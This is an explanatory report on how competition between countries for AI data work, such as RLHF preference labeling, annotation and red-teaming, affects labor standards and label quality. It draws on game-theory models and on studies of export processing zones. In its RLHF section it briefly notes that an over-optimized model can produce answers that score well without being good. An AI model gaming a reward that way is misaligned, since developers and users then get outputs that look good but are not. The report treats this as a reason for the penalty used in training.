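# How competition between countries for AI data work affects labor standards and the quality of human feedback

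## What AI data work is and how it reaches other countries

AI data work is paid human labor that produces, labels, ranks or checks data for AI systems. A worker may draw a box around a cyclist in a street photograph, mark a sentence as hate speech, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. The companies that build the systems seldom employ these workers themselves and usually buy the work through other firms, often from lower-wage countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. Governments there compete for the jobs, which raises the worry, as with garment factories and call centers, that each country will relax its labor protections to keep the work from going elsewhere. Developers also use the workers' judgments to train and check their models, so if tired or hurried people judge badly, the models may learn from their mistakes.

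### One preference label, from start to finish

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how the company turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people judge better. The models have changed a great deal since then, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes the same basic pipeline.

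AI data work starts with written instructions from the buyer, meaning the AI company that orders and uses the work. OpenAI asked its labelers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When those aims conflicted, labelers were told to put helpfulness first while producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeler who favored a useful answer containing a small falsehood could therefore have been right during training and wrong during evaluation.

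The next step is to recruit workers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a vendor (a firm that sells data work to buyers and employs or contracts the workers). In a screening test, candidates labeled texts for sensitive content and ranked model outputs. OpenAI measured how often each candidate agreed with its researchers' labels and rankings, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. Those who passed received training and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

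The worker then sees a prompt, such as a request to summarize a news article, along with four to nine outputs from the model, and ranks them from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, from six pairs for four outputs to 36 for nine. Each pair has a preference label, which records which output is better. OpenAI's data for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.

These labels train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of a person. If *r*(A) is the score it gives output A, it predicts that a labeler will prefer A to B with probability σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, so each label raises the preferred output's score and lowers the other's, and a mistaken label moves both in the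 wrong direction. OpenAI's reward models predicted the preferred output 69.6 percent of the time when tested on labelers whose choices were not used in training.

In the last step, developers use the reward model to train the AI system. InstructGPT produced answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to produce answers that scored higher. A penalty kept it from changing too much from its starting point, since a model optimized too heavily for the score can produce answers that score well without being good. Workers labeled nothing in this step, but the scores were based on the earlier choices of a few dozen contractors, none of whom had seen the new answers. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference labels, a method called direct preference optimization, but they depend on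 the labels just as much.

OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, about the same as the 73 percent agreement among researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summarization. Many comparisons are close, which makes it harder to assess oversight quality, meaning how accurately and consistently human judgments identify the model behavior that the developer should reward or reject. Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, but two workers who use the same bad shortcut will agree with each other. Accuracy needs a reference point, and Coyne argues that developers are often vague about theirs. If annotators are there to extend the designers' own judgment, the designers' answers are the standard, and gold questions (tasks with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary ones to test a worker's care) are a sensible check. If annotators supply evidence about a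 fact, the fact is the standard. If they stand in for the public and have some authority of their own, their disagreement may be exactly what the developer needs to record rather than treat as error. Developers do not always publish agreement rates. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections had no agreement statistics.

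### The tasks that still use people

AI data work includes several jobs besides ranking answers. Annotation, the oldest and broadest, means labeling images, text, audio or model outputs. Safety labeling is a type of annotation in which workers mark violent, sexual or hateful material so that developers can build filters against it. In red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, people write prompts designed to make a model misbehave. In expert rating, doctors, lawyers or other professionals write and grade answers in their own field.

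People were still doing all of these kinds of work in 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage doesn't state how many workers there are or which countries they work in. Older-style annotation also continued into 2026. Until April, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi supplied workers to train Meta's AI systems, including the one in its camera glasses. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most model providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

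However, AI models now do much of the judging. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes developers generating training data from written specifications of good behavior, while human feedback remains central. The price difference explains much of the shift. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues trained three small open models on human or AI-generated preference data, spending the same amount on each type. They put the cost of a human example at about $1.30, based on one earlier project, and that of an AI-generated example at one to two cents. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-generated data did as well or better. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human examples, human data overtook the best AI-generated result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarization.

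This result is tentative because another AI model decided which answers won, and its choices matched those of two human checkers in only 66 to 78 percent of comparisons. The tasks were everyday ones that involved no red-teaming and required no professional knowledge. Gains from AI-generated data also leveled off after a few hundred dollars of spending, whereas human data kept improving the models as spending rose. Still, the comparison suggests that a worker in Nairobi or Manila who produces routine preference labels now competes with software as well as with workers in other countries.

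Demand has held up better for work that can't be checked automatically. A model can learn coding by trial and error because a computer can test whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a laid-off content writer who joined several hundred people on one such project. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then ideal answers, then long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal, and each task took hours. Mercor, the firm that hired her, reports that about 30,000 professionals work through it in a typical week. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies Mercor supplies. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for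 Human Contractors to Train AI*, put the AI-training revenue of Handshake, a similar business, at nearly $1 billion a year.

### Offices, platforms and the missing employer

Data work reaches other countries through two main channels, business process outsourcing (BPO) and online platforms. A BPO firm does office tasks for a client, often from abroad, and usually has premises, shifts and staff on its payroll. A platform is a website that gives out tasks to workers whom it usually treats as self-employed. They work from home and are paid by the task or project, on some sites only when the client approves the result. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) gives Sama, which has offices in Nairobi, as an example of a BPO firm and Outlier, which Scale AI owns, as an example of a platform. Some companies combine the two. Appen usually counts as a BPO firm but also relies on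 a large pool of "contributors" who are not employees, so a worker's contract is a better guide than the company's label.

In the BPO channel, Meta had a service contract with Sama, which employed the staff in Nairobi. The staff had no contract with Meta, although one worker told Arends that they spent the night shift working in Meta's software while a Meta system logged their productivity and bathroom breaks. In April 2026 Meta gave Sama notice that it was ending the engagement, and Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies. Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama said that it had complied with Kenyan law.

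On a platform the chain can be longer and harder to see. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* recounts that Kenyan workers on Remotasks, a site that Scale AI ran, did not know that Scale AI was behind it or which AI company would use their labels. Projects had code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". The content writer whom 凤凰网 follows answered an advertisement from one company, signed with Mercor, and knew the buyer only as "the client". When that client's project ended after a few days, she had no one to take it up with. Scale AI describes people on Remotasks as independent contractors who choose when and how much to work, and if that is right, they have no employer.

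The buyer is rarely the legal employer because employment duties generally fall on whoever hires the worker, and the buyer has purchased a service from another company. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, describes the result as a mismatch between where companies extract the value and where the law assigns responsibility for working conditions. Courts may narrow this gap. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, note a Kenyan ruling that content moderators could sue a social media company over mass layoffs. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) mentions reports that Scale AI settled claims of misclassifying contractors in California.

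Buyers have a good deal of power over conditions. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a March 2026 study by Silva for the Dutch research center SOMO, used public records to identify at least 30 intermediaries supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone appeared to use 18. The real total is probably higher, since the companies rarely disclose their suppliers. A buyer with that many vendors can drop one easily, but the vendor may struggle to survive the loss. Silva found that single clients accounted for between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. Appen lost roughly 30 percent of its income when Google left in 2024. Buyers can also take stakes in vendors. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI.

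### Where the workers are

A company's address is a poor guide to where its data workers are. Twenty of Silva's 30 intermediaries have their headquarters in the United States, but many of them recruit worldwide. A worker's nationality can also differ from her host country, which is the country where she lives and works. AFP (2025) interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five labeling platforms from her home in Medellín. Her host country is Colombia, so Colombian law is the obvious place to look for her protections. Nineteen of OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers answered a survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22 percent each, and Americans made up 17 percent, but this is a tiny sample from one project. Richer countries have plenty of data workers too. The American union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them in the United States and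 found that poor conditions were widespread there as well. In January 2026, workers who train AI for Meta at an outsourcing firm in Dublin went on strike.

Nobody knows how many data workers there are. AFP writes of "millions". Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, its task marketplace, but that is a sales claim about availability and may have little to do with how many people are active. Du and Okolo cite a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data laborers. The upper figure would be about one in twenty people alive, so it probably includes all kinds of online gig work. The estimates differ partly because some researchers count social media moderators and others don't. Double counting also contributes, since a tally of platform accounts would include Fuentes five times.

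### The chain from competition to the model

Labor standards are workers' protections on pay, hours, safety, dismissal and the right to organize. Standards in law, which are the protections written in statutes, can differ greatly from standards in practice, which are the protections workers receive once enforcement is taken into account. The Philippines has a legal minimum wage, but workers there who labeled data for Scale AI reported earning less, according to press accounts that Silva collected. Whether the law covers a worker matters as much as whether it is enforced. Kenya has no law specific to data annotation, but Sama's employees could at least look to the redundancy rules in the Employment Act. A self-employed platform worker in Kenya would struggle to find anyone to hold to those rules.

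A race to the bottom occurs when governments lower such protections in response to one another, to win or keep work that can move between countries. The idea is much older than AI. It developed partly around export processing zones (EPZs), where exporting firms get tax, customs or regulatory privileges, and was later applied to office work in the BPO industry. Silva argues that data work carries the same danger because companies can move it across borders so quickly, but her evidence mostly concerns how buyers treat vendors rather than how governments respond to one another.

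For competition between countries to end up damaging an AI model, four things have to be true:

1. Competition for data work leads host countries to lower their labor standards, in law or in practice.
2. Lower standards make conditions worse for the people who do the work.
3. Worse conditions lead those people to produce worse labels.
4. Worse labels weaken the training or the checking of the model.

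Any of these could be false even if the others are true. A buyer may choose a country for its English or its time zone, in which case weaker labor protections would not attract that buyer. Platform workers may lose little when a government relaxes rules that never covered them. People can label carefully in bad jobs, particularly if they could be fired for carelessness, and a developer may catch many errors before training or outvote them with other workers' labels. There is ample testimony that data workers in Kenya and elsewhere have been treated badly, but it does not establish whether competition between governments is the cause or whether the models are worse as a result.

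## When competition between countries lowers labor standards

The worry that competition between countries holds down labor standards is more than two centuries old. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) traces the logic to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who outlined it in 1788. The founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO) made the same argument in their 1919 treaty, which says that a nation without humane working conditions stands in the way of others that want to improve theirs. Whether the logic applies to an industry depends mainly on how much work would move if one country relaxed its rules. A simple game-theory model gives a rough idea of how much work would have to move for it to apply.

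### Two countries with 1,000 jobs each

Suppose that two host countries have 1,000 data-work jobs each, and that each government chooses either strict or lax labor protections. A job is worth 6 to the host country, counting wages, taxes and local spending. It is worth another 2 if protections are strict, because the worker is safer and harder to dismiss unfairly. If one country is lax while the other is strict, a share *m* of the strict country's jobs moves to the lax one. The numbers are only illustrative. Each government's total is then:

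| Own rules | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8,000 | 8,000 × (1 − *m*) |
| Lax | 6,000 × (1 + *m*) | 6,000 |

If its rival is strict, a country gains from lax standards when 6,000 × (1 + *m*) is more than 8,000, which means *m* is above 1/3. If the rival is lax, the country gains from lax standards when 8,000 × (1 − *m*) is less than 6,000, which means *m* is above 1/4.

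When *m* is above 1/3, lax is the better choice whatever the rival does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. If half the jobs would move, a government that undercuts a strict rival raises its own total from 8,000 to 9,000 and leaves the rival with 4,000. The rival can then raise its total to 6,000 by going lax too. Each country ends up with the 1,000 jobs it started with, but with worse protections and a total of 6,000 instead of 8,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

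When *m*, the share of jobs that would move to a country with lower labor standards, is below 1/4, a country does better by keeping strict standards whatever other countries do. For example, if a tenth of the jobs would move, undercutting brings in 100 jobs but lowers the country's total payoff to 6,600.

When *m* is between 1/4 and 1/3, each government does best by matching the other. At *m* = 0.3, a government with a strict rival gets 8,000 by staying strict and 7,800 by undercutting it. With a lax rival, it gets 6,000 by being lax too and 5,600 by staying strict. Both matching outcomes are stable, since neither government gains by changing alone. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Hyde (2004), in *A Stag Hunt Account and Defense of Transnational Labour Standards*,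 argues that international labor standards exist to solve problems of this kind. India, Pakistan and Bangladesh would all gain if their children went to school instead of to work, but each has reason to hold back if it expects another to keep allowing child labor and attract the investment that depends on it.

The legal scholar Guy Davidov replied that poorer countries often have no way to attract investment except by cutting labor costs. In terms of the game, Davidov thinks *m* is above 1/3 and Hyde thinks it is lower. Menashe (2020), in *The Race to the Bottom Revisited*, considers the choice between the two games unimportant because governments need to trust one another in both. But a government that is sure its rival will stay strict has no reason to cheat in a stag hunt, while in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would still gain by cheating.

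Menashe argues that governments cooperate more easily because they deal with each other repeatedly. With *m* at 1/2, a country that undercuts gains 1,000 a year until its rival responds, then loses 2,000 a year compared with staying strict. If the response comes quickly, undercutting appeals only to a government that cares little about later years, perhaps because it faces an election. The threat of a response deters undercutting less if the rival can't see it, for example when a labor ministry quietly stops sending out inspectors.

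Two strict countries start to undercut each other only when *m* is above 1/3, but neither of two lax countries will tighten its rules alone once *m* is above 1/4. Competition can therefore keep lax rules in place more easily than it can weaken strict ones. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi discuss this possibility as "regulatory chill". It is hard to observe because it consists of laws that were never passed, but it may be the more likely danger in data work, where many countries have few specific protections to repeal.

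The thresholds also depend on how much a government values the jobs. If a job is worth *v*, plus *b* under strict rules, lax rules are dominant when *m* is above *b*/*v* and strict rules are dominant when *m* is below *b*/(*v* + *b*). A government that values each job at 18 instead of 6 would undercut a strict rival whenever *m* is above 1/9. Such a government might be overvaluing the work. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) cites research by Rani and Furrer, who see data work as a poor use of skilled people in countries that have too few of them.

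Small countries have more to gain from undercutting than large ones. If one country has 1,000 jobs and its rival has 10,000, the small country gains by undercutting once *m* is above 1/30, assuming it has enough workers, because a thirtieth of its rival's jobs would enlarge its own industry by a third. The large country would lose by going lax even if it took all of the small country's jobs. It would go lax only in defense, once *m* is above 1/4. In *The Race to the Bottom, from the Bottom*, Chau and Kanbur (2006) found a similar dependence on size in a fuller model of poor countries exporting to rich ones. Whether a race could happen in their model depended on demand in the rich countries, the relative sizes of the large exporters, and how much of the market small exporters held.

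### How much work would move

A buyer who moves work to a country with laxer rules saves roughly labor's share of the price times the percentage that strict rules add to labor costs. Suppose labor makes up 60 percent of a vendor's price and strict rules make it 10 percent more expensive. A vendor in a lax country can then charge about 6 percent less, which saves the buyer $60,000 a year on a $1 million contract. If retraining costs $100,000, the buyer won't move a one-year project but may move a three-year one. Data work is mostly done by people at screens, so labor's share is probably high, which makes *m* higher than it would be for a chip factory.

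The need to retrain workers keeps less work from moving between countries than this example suggests. A buyer starting a new project has to train workers anyway, so it can send that project to a cheaper country even if its existing work stays where it is. Vendors with high turnover have to keep training new workers even if they don't move. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes Egyptian firms that hire university-level workers, in some cases mostly young unmarried women who stay for two or three years. A vendor may also have few local facilities to give up. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 data annotation and content moderation firms on the continent, and some, such as Sigma AI and Toloka AI, use African workers without having offices there.

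Work that depends on language is harder to move. In Madagascar, where French is an official language, small and medium-sized firms serve mainly French clients, according to *Where does AI come from?* Such a client is unlikely to switch to Manila for a 6 percent saving if the task involves reading French, though it might if the task is drawing boxes around cars. Time zones matter when workers must respond to events as they happen, but a vendor can often get around this with a night shift, which puts the burden on the workers. Laws or contracts that restrict where personal data may go can rule out a country altogether. Some of the French clients also require confidentiality, which is easier to maintain in an office than in hundreds of homes.

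Buyers may exclude countries for reasons unrelated to labor law. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* reports that leading companies reserve some of the best-paid tasks for workers with a particular language or country of residence, and prefer North America. Workers in excluded countries get lower-paid tasks from less visible intermediaries. Relaxing labor law would not make these workers eligible for the better-paid tasks, but it might help their countries compete with one another for the rest.

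Moving a project can also change the quality of the labels. *Quality Assured* (2024) compared annotation companies with Amazon's Mechanical Turk on the same images. About 20 percent of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk were spam, while the companies produced no spam and charged between 24.5 and 81.5 percent of the Mechanical Turk price. The study compared types of provider, so it doesn't show how much quality a buyer would lose by moving a project from Kenya to India. But differences this large could easily outweigh a 6 percent saving, and they show that price doesn't reliably predict a new provider's quality.

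All this makes *m* very different for different pairs of countries. Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, cite South Korea, where minimum wages rose sharply in 2017 and 2018. Korean firms with foreign subsidiaries moved some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries in East Asia. Im and McLaren built a model around this difference, in which companies divide production into tasks and do each one wherever it is cheapest, and better working conditions make labor less productive. If the countries are good at different tasks, opening up to more of them leads each one to tighten its standards, because trade makes people richer, so they want better conditions, and foreign customers bear part of the cost. If newcomers are good at the same tasks as an existing host, they pull down its wages, and stricter rules in the host country drive work toward them, so each similar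 newcomer weakens the host's standards a little further.

Even so, standards in this model never fall below the level that the country would have chosen without any trade. This seriously challenges the usual account of a race to the bottom, but it depends on some strong assumptions. Everybody in the model has a job, so stricter rules lower pay but never cause unemployment, which is what many governments fear most. The two-country game instead fixes pay, so stricter rules affect only jobs. Both models suggest that the main threat to a country's standards is competition from similar countries. Chan and Ross make the same point in *Racing to the bottom* about labor-intensive manufacturing, where they say poorer countries such as China and Mexico compete with one another. For ranking chatbot answers in English, the similar countries would include Kenya, India and the Philippines.

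Whether investors favor weak standards is disputed. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, reviewed studies of foreign investment and found mixed results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the race possible in theory but unsupported by the data. But a government acts on its own estimate of *m*, which may be wrong. Davies and Vadlamannati point out in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011) that a race could start simply because politicians believe lower standards attract investment.

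### Four things called a race to the bottom

People use "race to the bottom" to describe at least four situations. In one, standards were always low. AFP notes that Kenya, like many other host countries, has no law on data annotation. Context, a news site, reports that experts see lax labor rules and low wages as the norm in the industry. A country whose protections were weak before it got its first labeling contract has not lowered its standards. Fear of losing work may be one reason those protections stay weak, but poverty and domestic politics are others.

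A government may also lower its standards by changing the law. In 2014 India began cutting regulation to attract foreign investment and climb the World Bank's now-discontinued Ease of Doing Business rankings. Im and McLaren report that workplace fires and accidents then surged, with 6,500 deaths between 2015 and 2020, and that some commentators blamed the policy. The competitive motive is clear, but the link to the deaths is less clear because accidents can also rise when industry grows.

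A government may instead leave the law alone and enforce it less. Leaving an inspector's post vacant attracts far less attention at home and abroad than repealing a right to strike. Davies and Vadlamannati found that countries' standards moved together more clearly in enforcement than in law, although they acknowledge that some governments may be unable to enforce their rules. Inspectors can easily miss data work. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, a worker whose contract says "customer service representative" may also be labeling data and moderating content.

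Finally, buyers may seek out cheaper countries without any government lowering its standards. After the Rana Plaza clothing factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,136 workers, the authorities enforced safety rules more strictly. Some Western companies then seem to have moved orders to Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia, which didn't have to relax any rules to get them. CWA means roughly this when it argues that the AI industry is driving a "race to the bottom" in rich and poor countries alike. Sachenbacher and Wagner, in *A new form of 'racing to the bottom'?*, likewise argue that competition within the global data work industry holds down wages and makes it harder for workers to organize.

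Workers can suffer in all four situations, but only the changes to law or enforcement can be a race between governments, and only if governments make them in response to what other governments did. If the only change is that buyers are moving their work elsewhere, a promise by governments not to undercut one another would change little. Evidence of a race would have to show a country weakening its rules or enforcement after a close competitor had done so. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi stress that the direction of change matters, because standards would also move together if countries copied one another's improvements.

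### Tax breaks and labor law

Governments can also compete by taxing companies less. Davies and Vadlamannati cite research which found that countries in Latin America and Africa compete through tax holidays, periods when a new investor pays little or no tax. A tax holiday costs the treasury money, but it doesn't change workers' legal hours, minimum pay or right to organize.

Tax breaks might protect labor standards by giving governments something else to offer. Suppose that a tax break costs the host 1 per job and attracts as many jobs as lax rules would. A strict country that offers it gets 7 per job, while a lax country gets 6, so a government that wants to undercut its rival should choose the tax break. Undercutting with a tax break is also worthwhile at lower values of *m*, down to 1/7. Countries could compete on tax while their labor laws stayed the same, so evidence of tax competition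 does not show that they are also competing on labor standards.

Tax concessions and weaker labor standards can still go together. Some export processing zones offer both tax privileges and exemptions from labor rules, and a government that gives up revenue may have less to spend on labor inspectors. Neither concession suits every part of the industry, however. A tax holiday is worth little to a platform that has no local company to tax, and platforms that already treat their workers as self-employed gain little from a weaker dismissal law.

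### Other accounts of what competition does

Some researchers think the game starts from a false assumption, because good protections can make workers more productive. A limit on working hours may reduce errors, and a firm that can't easily dismiss people has more reason to train them. Menashe draws on studies of a dataset of labor laws in 117 countries from 1970 to 2013. In certain countries, limits on working time and laws on dismissal were associated with higher productivity. Hyde argues in *The International Labor Organization in the Stag Hunt for Global Labor Rights* that countries gain no comparative advantage from most very low labor standards. If that is right, strict rules add little to what the buyer pays, and *m* is small.

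These are correlations, and Menashe says the benefits take time and are most likely when enforcement is effective. Im and McLaren cite a study of responsible sourcing in Costa Rica that looked for a productivity gain and found none. One possible reason vendors don't adopt profitable protections on their own is that buyers can't tell which vendor's labels are better, so a careful vendor gets no reward. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) asks whether more accurate annotation would give AI developers an incentive to pay for better working conditions.

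Buyers may also bring higher standards with them. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, call this the "California effect", after California's strict limits on car emissions, which spread to carmakers elsewhere. Companies that sell in countries with strong labor rights face pressure from unions, campaigners and shareholders, and pass it on to their suppliers. In the game, this could make *m* negative, so that a country would lose work by going lax. Across 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002, those that exported to markets with stronger legal protections tended to have stronger labor laws themselves a few years later. The link with actual practice was weaker. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash acknowledge that the statistics alone can't distinguish upward pressure from downward, but they infer that it was upward because governments rarely weaken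 their labor laws.

From 1999 to 2004, the United States gave Cambodia's clothing industry more access to the American market in return for Cambodia enforcing its labor laws, and International Labour Organization monitors checked the factories. Several American buyers increased their orders. But Cambodia was responding to a trade agreement between governments, with outside inspection, and no such agreement was needed to sell labeled data.

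The California effect depends on three conditions, which data work only partly meets. The buyer's home market has to be large, as it is for the big American AI companies. Campaigners there have to be strong enough to influence those companies, which is harder when the companies seldom name their suppliers. And the effect is strongest for standards that can be checked on the product itself. A regulator can measure a car's emissions, but no test of a chatbot will reveal whether the people who ranked its answers had breaks. The effect would also vary with the client. Malagasy firms that work for French companies might face some pressure to improve, while Egyptian firms that work for clients in China and the Gulf might face less.

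On a less hopeful account, strict rules price poor countries out of the work altogether. This goes further than Davidov's point about labor costs, because the jobs could disappear even if all host countries tightened their rules together. Suppose a share *q* of the jobs would vanish if both countries were strict. Each would then get 8,000 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 6,000 each gets when both are lax if *q* is above 1/4. An agreement to stay strict would then hurt both countries. This is a real possibility for routine labels, because software can produce them much more cheaply than people can.

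It is hard to tell from past cases how often this happens. After an international campaign against child labor in the soccer ball industry of Sialkot, Pakistan, Hyde found conflicting reports about whether production moved to monitored stitching centers or to India, where standards were even lower, and whether the children went to school or into worse jobs. The argument is also much stronger for some protections than for others. A rule that vendors must pay for completed work probably costs less than a large increase in the minimum wage.

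The accounts differ in what they predict when one host country changes its rules:

| Account | If the country tightens its rules | If the country relaxes its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Work moves to similar countries | Work arrives, and rivals relax their rules too |
| Productive protections | Most work stays, and output improves over several years | Little new work arrives, and productivity suffers |
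| Demanding buyers | Work stays or grows if buyers face pressure at home | Those buyers take their work elsewhere |
| Priced out of work | Jobs vanish, even if rivals tighten too | Total employment rises |

More than one of these accounts could be right, even within a single country. A limit on night shifts might prevent enough mistakes to cover its cost, while an expensive severance rule might lead clients to place their next contract abroad.

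## Evidence from export processing zones

Governments used export processing zones (EPZs) to compete for mobile work long before AI data work existed. Cirera and Lakshman (2014), in *The impact of export processing zones on employment, wages and labour conditions*, report that the number of countries with zones rose from 25 in 1975 to 130 in 2006. By then about 66 million people worked in zones, 40 million of them in China. Zones are therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether competition between countries lowers labor standards.

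However, not every zone relaxes labor law. Cirera and Lakshman sort the incentives into tax breaks, infrastructure such as cheap land and electricity, and exemptions from regulation. The exemptions usually apply to currency controls and rules on sending profits abroad, but in some zones they also cover working hours or the minimum wage.

### What 59 studies found

Cirera and Lakshman set out to collect all the evidence on how zones affect workers in developing countries. They searched academic databases and the ILO's library in English, Spanish and Portuguese, found 1,080 separate works and kept 59. They had planned to include only studies that compared zone workers with similar workers outside, but so few existed that they also accepted rougher comparisons and some purely descriptive studies. They gave more weight to the better comparisons.

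Whether a zone appears to pay more can depend on which outside firms it is compared with. Suppose that electronics firms pay $120 a month and clothing firms pay $100, whether or not they are in a zone. If four-fifths of the zone's workers are in electronics and four-fifths of the workers outside are in clothing, average pay is $116 in the zone and $104 outside. The zone appears to pay 12 percent more, although nobody would earn more by moving to the same job inside it. Comparing firms in the same industry removes this problem, and statistical studies can also allow for differences in workers' skills. But in some small countries, certain industries exist only in the zones, so there are no outside firms in the same industry to compare them with.

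Studies more often found higher wages in zones than lower ones. Five found lower wages, in Mexico, Mauritius, Kenya, Brazil and India, and several had mixed results. In the Philippines, Warr (1987) found that low-skilled workers earned the same inside and outside the zones, while skilled workers earned more inside. The more careful studies found that zone workers earned more than workers in the informal sector, but not consistently more or less than workers in formal private firms. Results differed even within Madagascar, where Cling, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud found that zone pay matched pay in other formal private firms, while Glick and Roubaud found that it was lower.

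Zones don't seem to widen the gap between men's and women's pay. Studies in the Dominican Republic, Mauritius and the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh found no effect or a slightly smaller gap. Zohir (2001) found a large gap in the Dhaka zone in Bangladesh, but factories outside the zone had a similar one.

It is harder to establish whether zones add jobs, because nobody can observe what investors would have done without them. Some researchers have asked workers what they did before. In one Chinese survey, 54 percent had already been working in factories or on farms. In Dhaka, about a third of the women and two-thirds of the men had left other jobs, mostly in clothing factories outside the zone. Other people may have filled the jobs these workers left, so the surveys don't measure the net effect. Cirera and Lakshman tentatively conclude that a significant share of zone employment is new.

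Results from the Philippines are less favorable. Sanders and Brown (2012) found that unemployment rose faster than average in the regions where zones had created the most jobs, apparently because the zones attracted more migrants than they could employ. A government that counts every zone job as a gain will overestimate what it gets in return for its concessions.

For unions and working hours, the comparisons point in different directions. Four studies found higher union membership inside zones, two found about the same and two found less. Three found shorter hours inside, two similar hours and three longer. Some of the figures that Cirera and Lakshman collected show how much the results vary:

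| Country | Measure | In zones | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Garment workers who belong to a union | 5% | 1% |
| Bangladesh | Workers with days of more than 10 hours | 30% | 72% |
| Kenya | Workers with weeks of more than 49 hours | 10% | 18% |
| Madagascar | Average weekly hours in industry | 53 | 44 |
| Honduras | Women with recent health problems | 44.6% | 7.1% |

The Honduran study compared zone workers with people applying for zone jobs, some of whom may not have been working at all, so its alarming figures may partly reflect the effects of having a job rather than of working in a zone. Two studies in Tijuana, Mexico, compared women in zone factories with women in other work. One found no difference in depression and the other no difference in illness. In the Dominican Republic, Liberato and Fennell (2007) found that zone work made women more likely to need hospital treatment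 but also improved health in their households, through better health benefits and preventive medicine. Most of the women in those zones made textiles and clothing, so the harm may come from that industry rather than from the zones.

Cirera and Lakshman suspect that the research is biased toward negative findings, because researchers often study places that have already had disputes. Most of the comparisons come from about a dozen countries, and a very large share are of clothing factories. They conclude that poor conditions in zones seem to result from legal exemptions or from weak enforcement across the country, rather than from zones as such. But an exemption that applies only in a zone is part of that zone's design, and it is the kind of concession a government would make to compete. A comparison within one country also can't rule out a race to the bottom, because if a government neglected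 inspections everywhere to stay competitive, conditions inside and outside its zones would look the same.

### Higher pay without unions

High pay and restrictions on unions can exist in the same zone because firms set the pay, while the government decides whether workers may form a union. A foreign exporter may pay more than the local rate to attract and keep experienced workers. It can easily withdraw a bonus when orders fall, but a union could contest the withdrawal. A strike just before a shipping date could also lose the firm an order, so an exporter may care more about preventing strikes than about saving a few percent on wages.

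Long hours can make monthly pay in the zones look better than it is. Glick and Roubaud put average monthly hours in Madagascar at 211 in zones and 187 in other private firms. At the same hourly rate, zone workers would earn 13 percent more each month because they work longer. Some of them may want the overtime, but studies in Mauritius and China found that overtime there was compulsory.

Union membership is a poor guide to whether workers are free to organize. Ver Beek (2001) found that most non-members in Honduran zones either disliked unions or feared that a union would cause trouble with management. Cirera and Lakshman treat both as reasons people might not join even where the law allows it, but a worker who stays out for fear of trouble with management has not made a free choice. Zohir reported that Bangladesh's zones banned unions altogether, so it is unclear what the 5 percent in the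 Bangladeshi figures had joined, although the two studies cover different periods.

### How governments weaken protections in zones

The simplest method is to exempt zone firms from part of the national law, as Togo did with its hiring rules. In 2003 the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions reported that Bangladesh and Kenya had relaxed health and safety standards in their zones. An exemption attracts a firm only if the rule would have cost it something. Cirera and Lakshman point out that a lower minimum wage may matter a great deal to a clothing factory but very little to an electronics company, which tends to pay more anyway.

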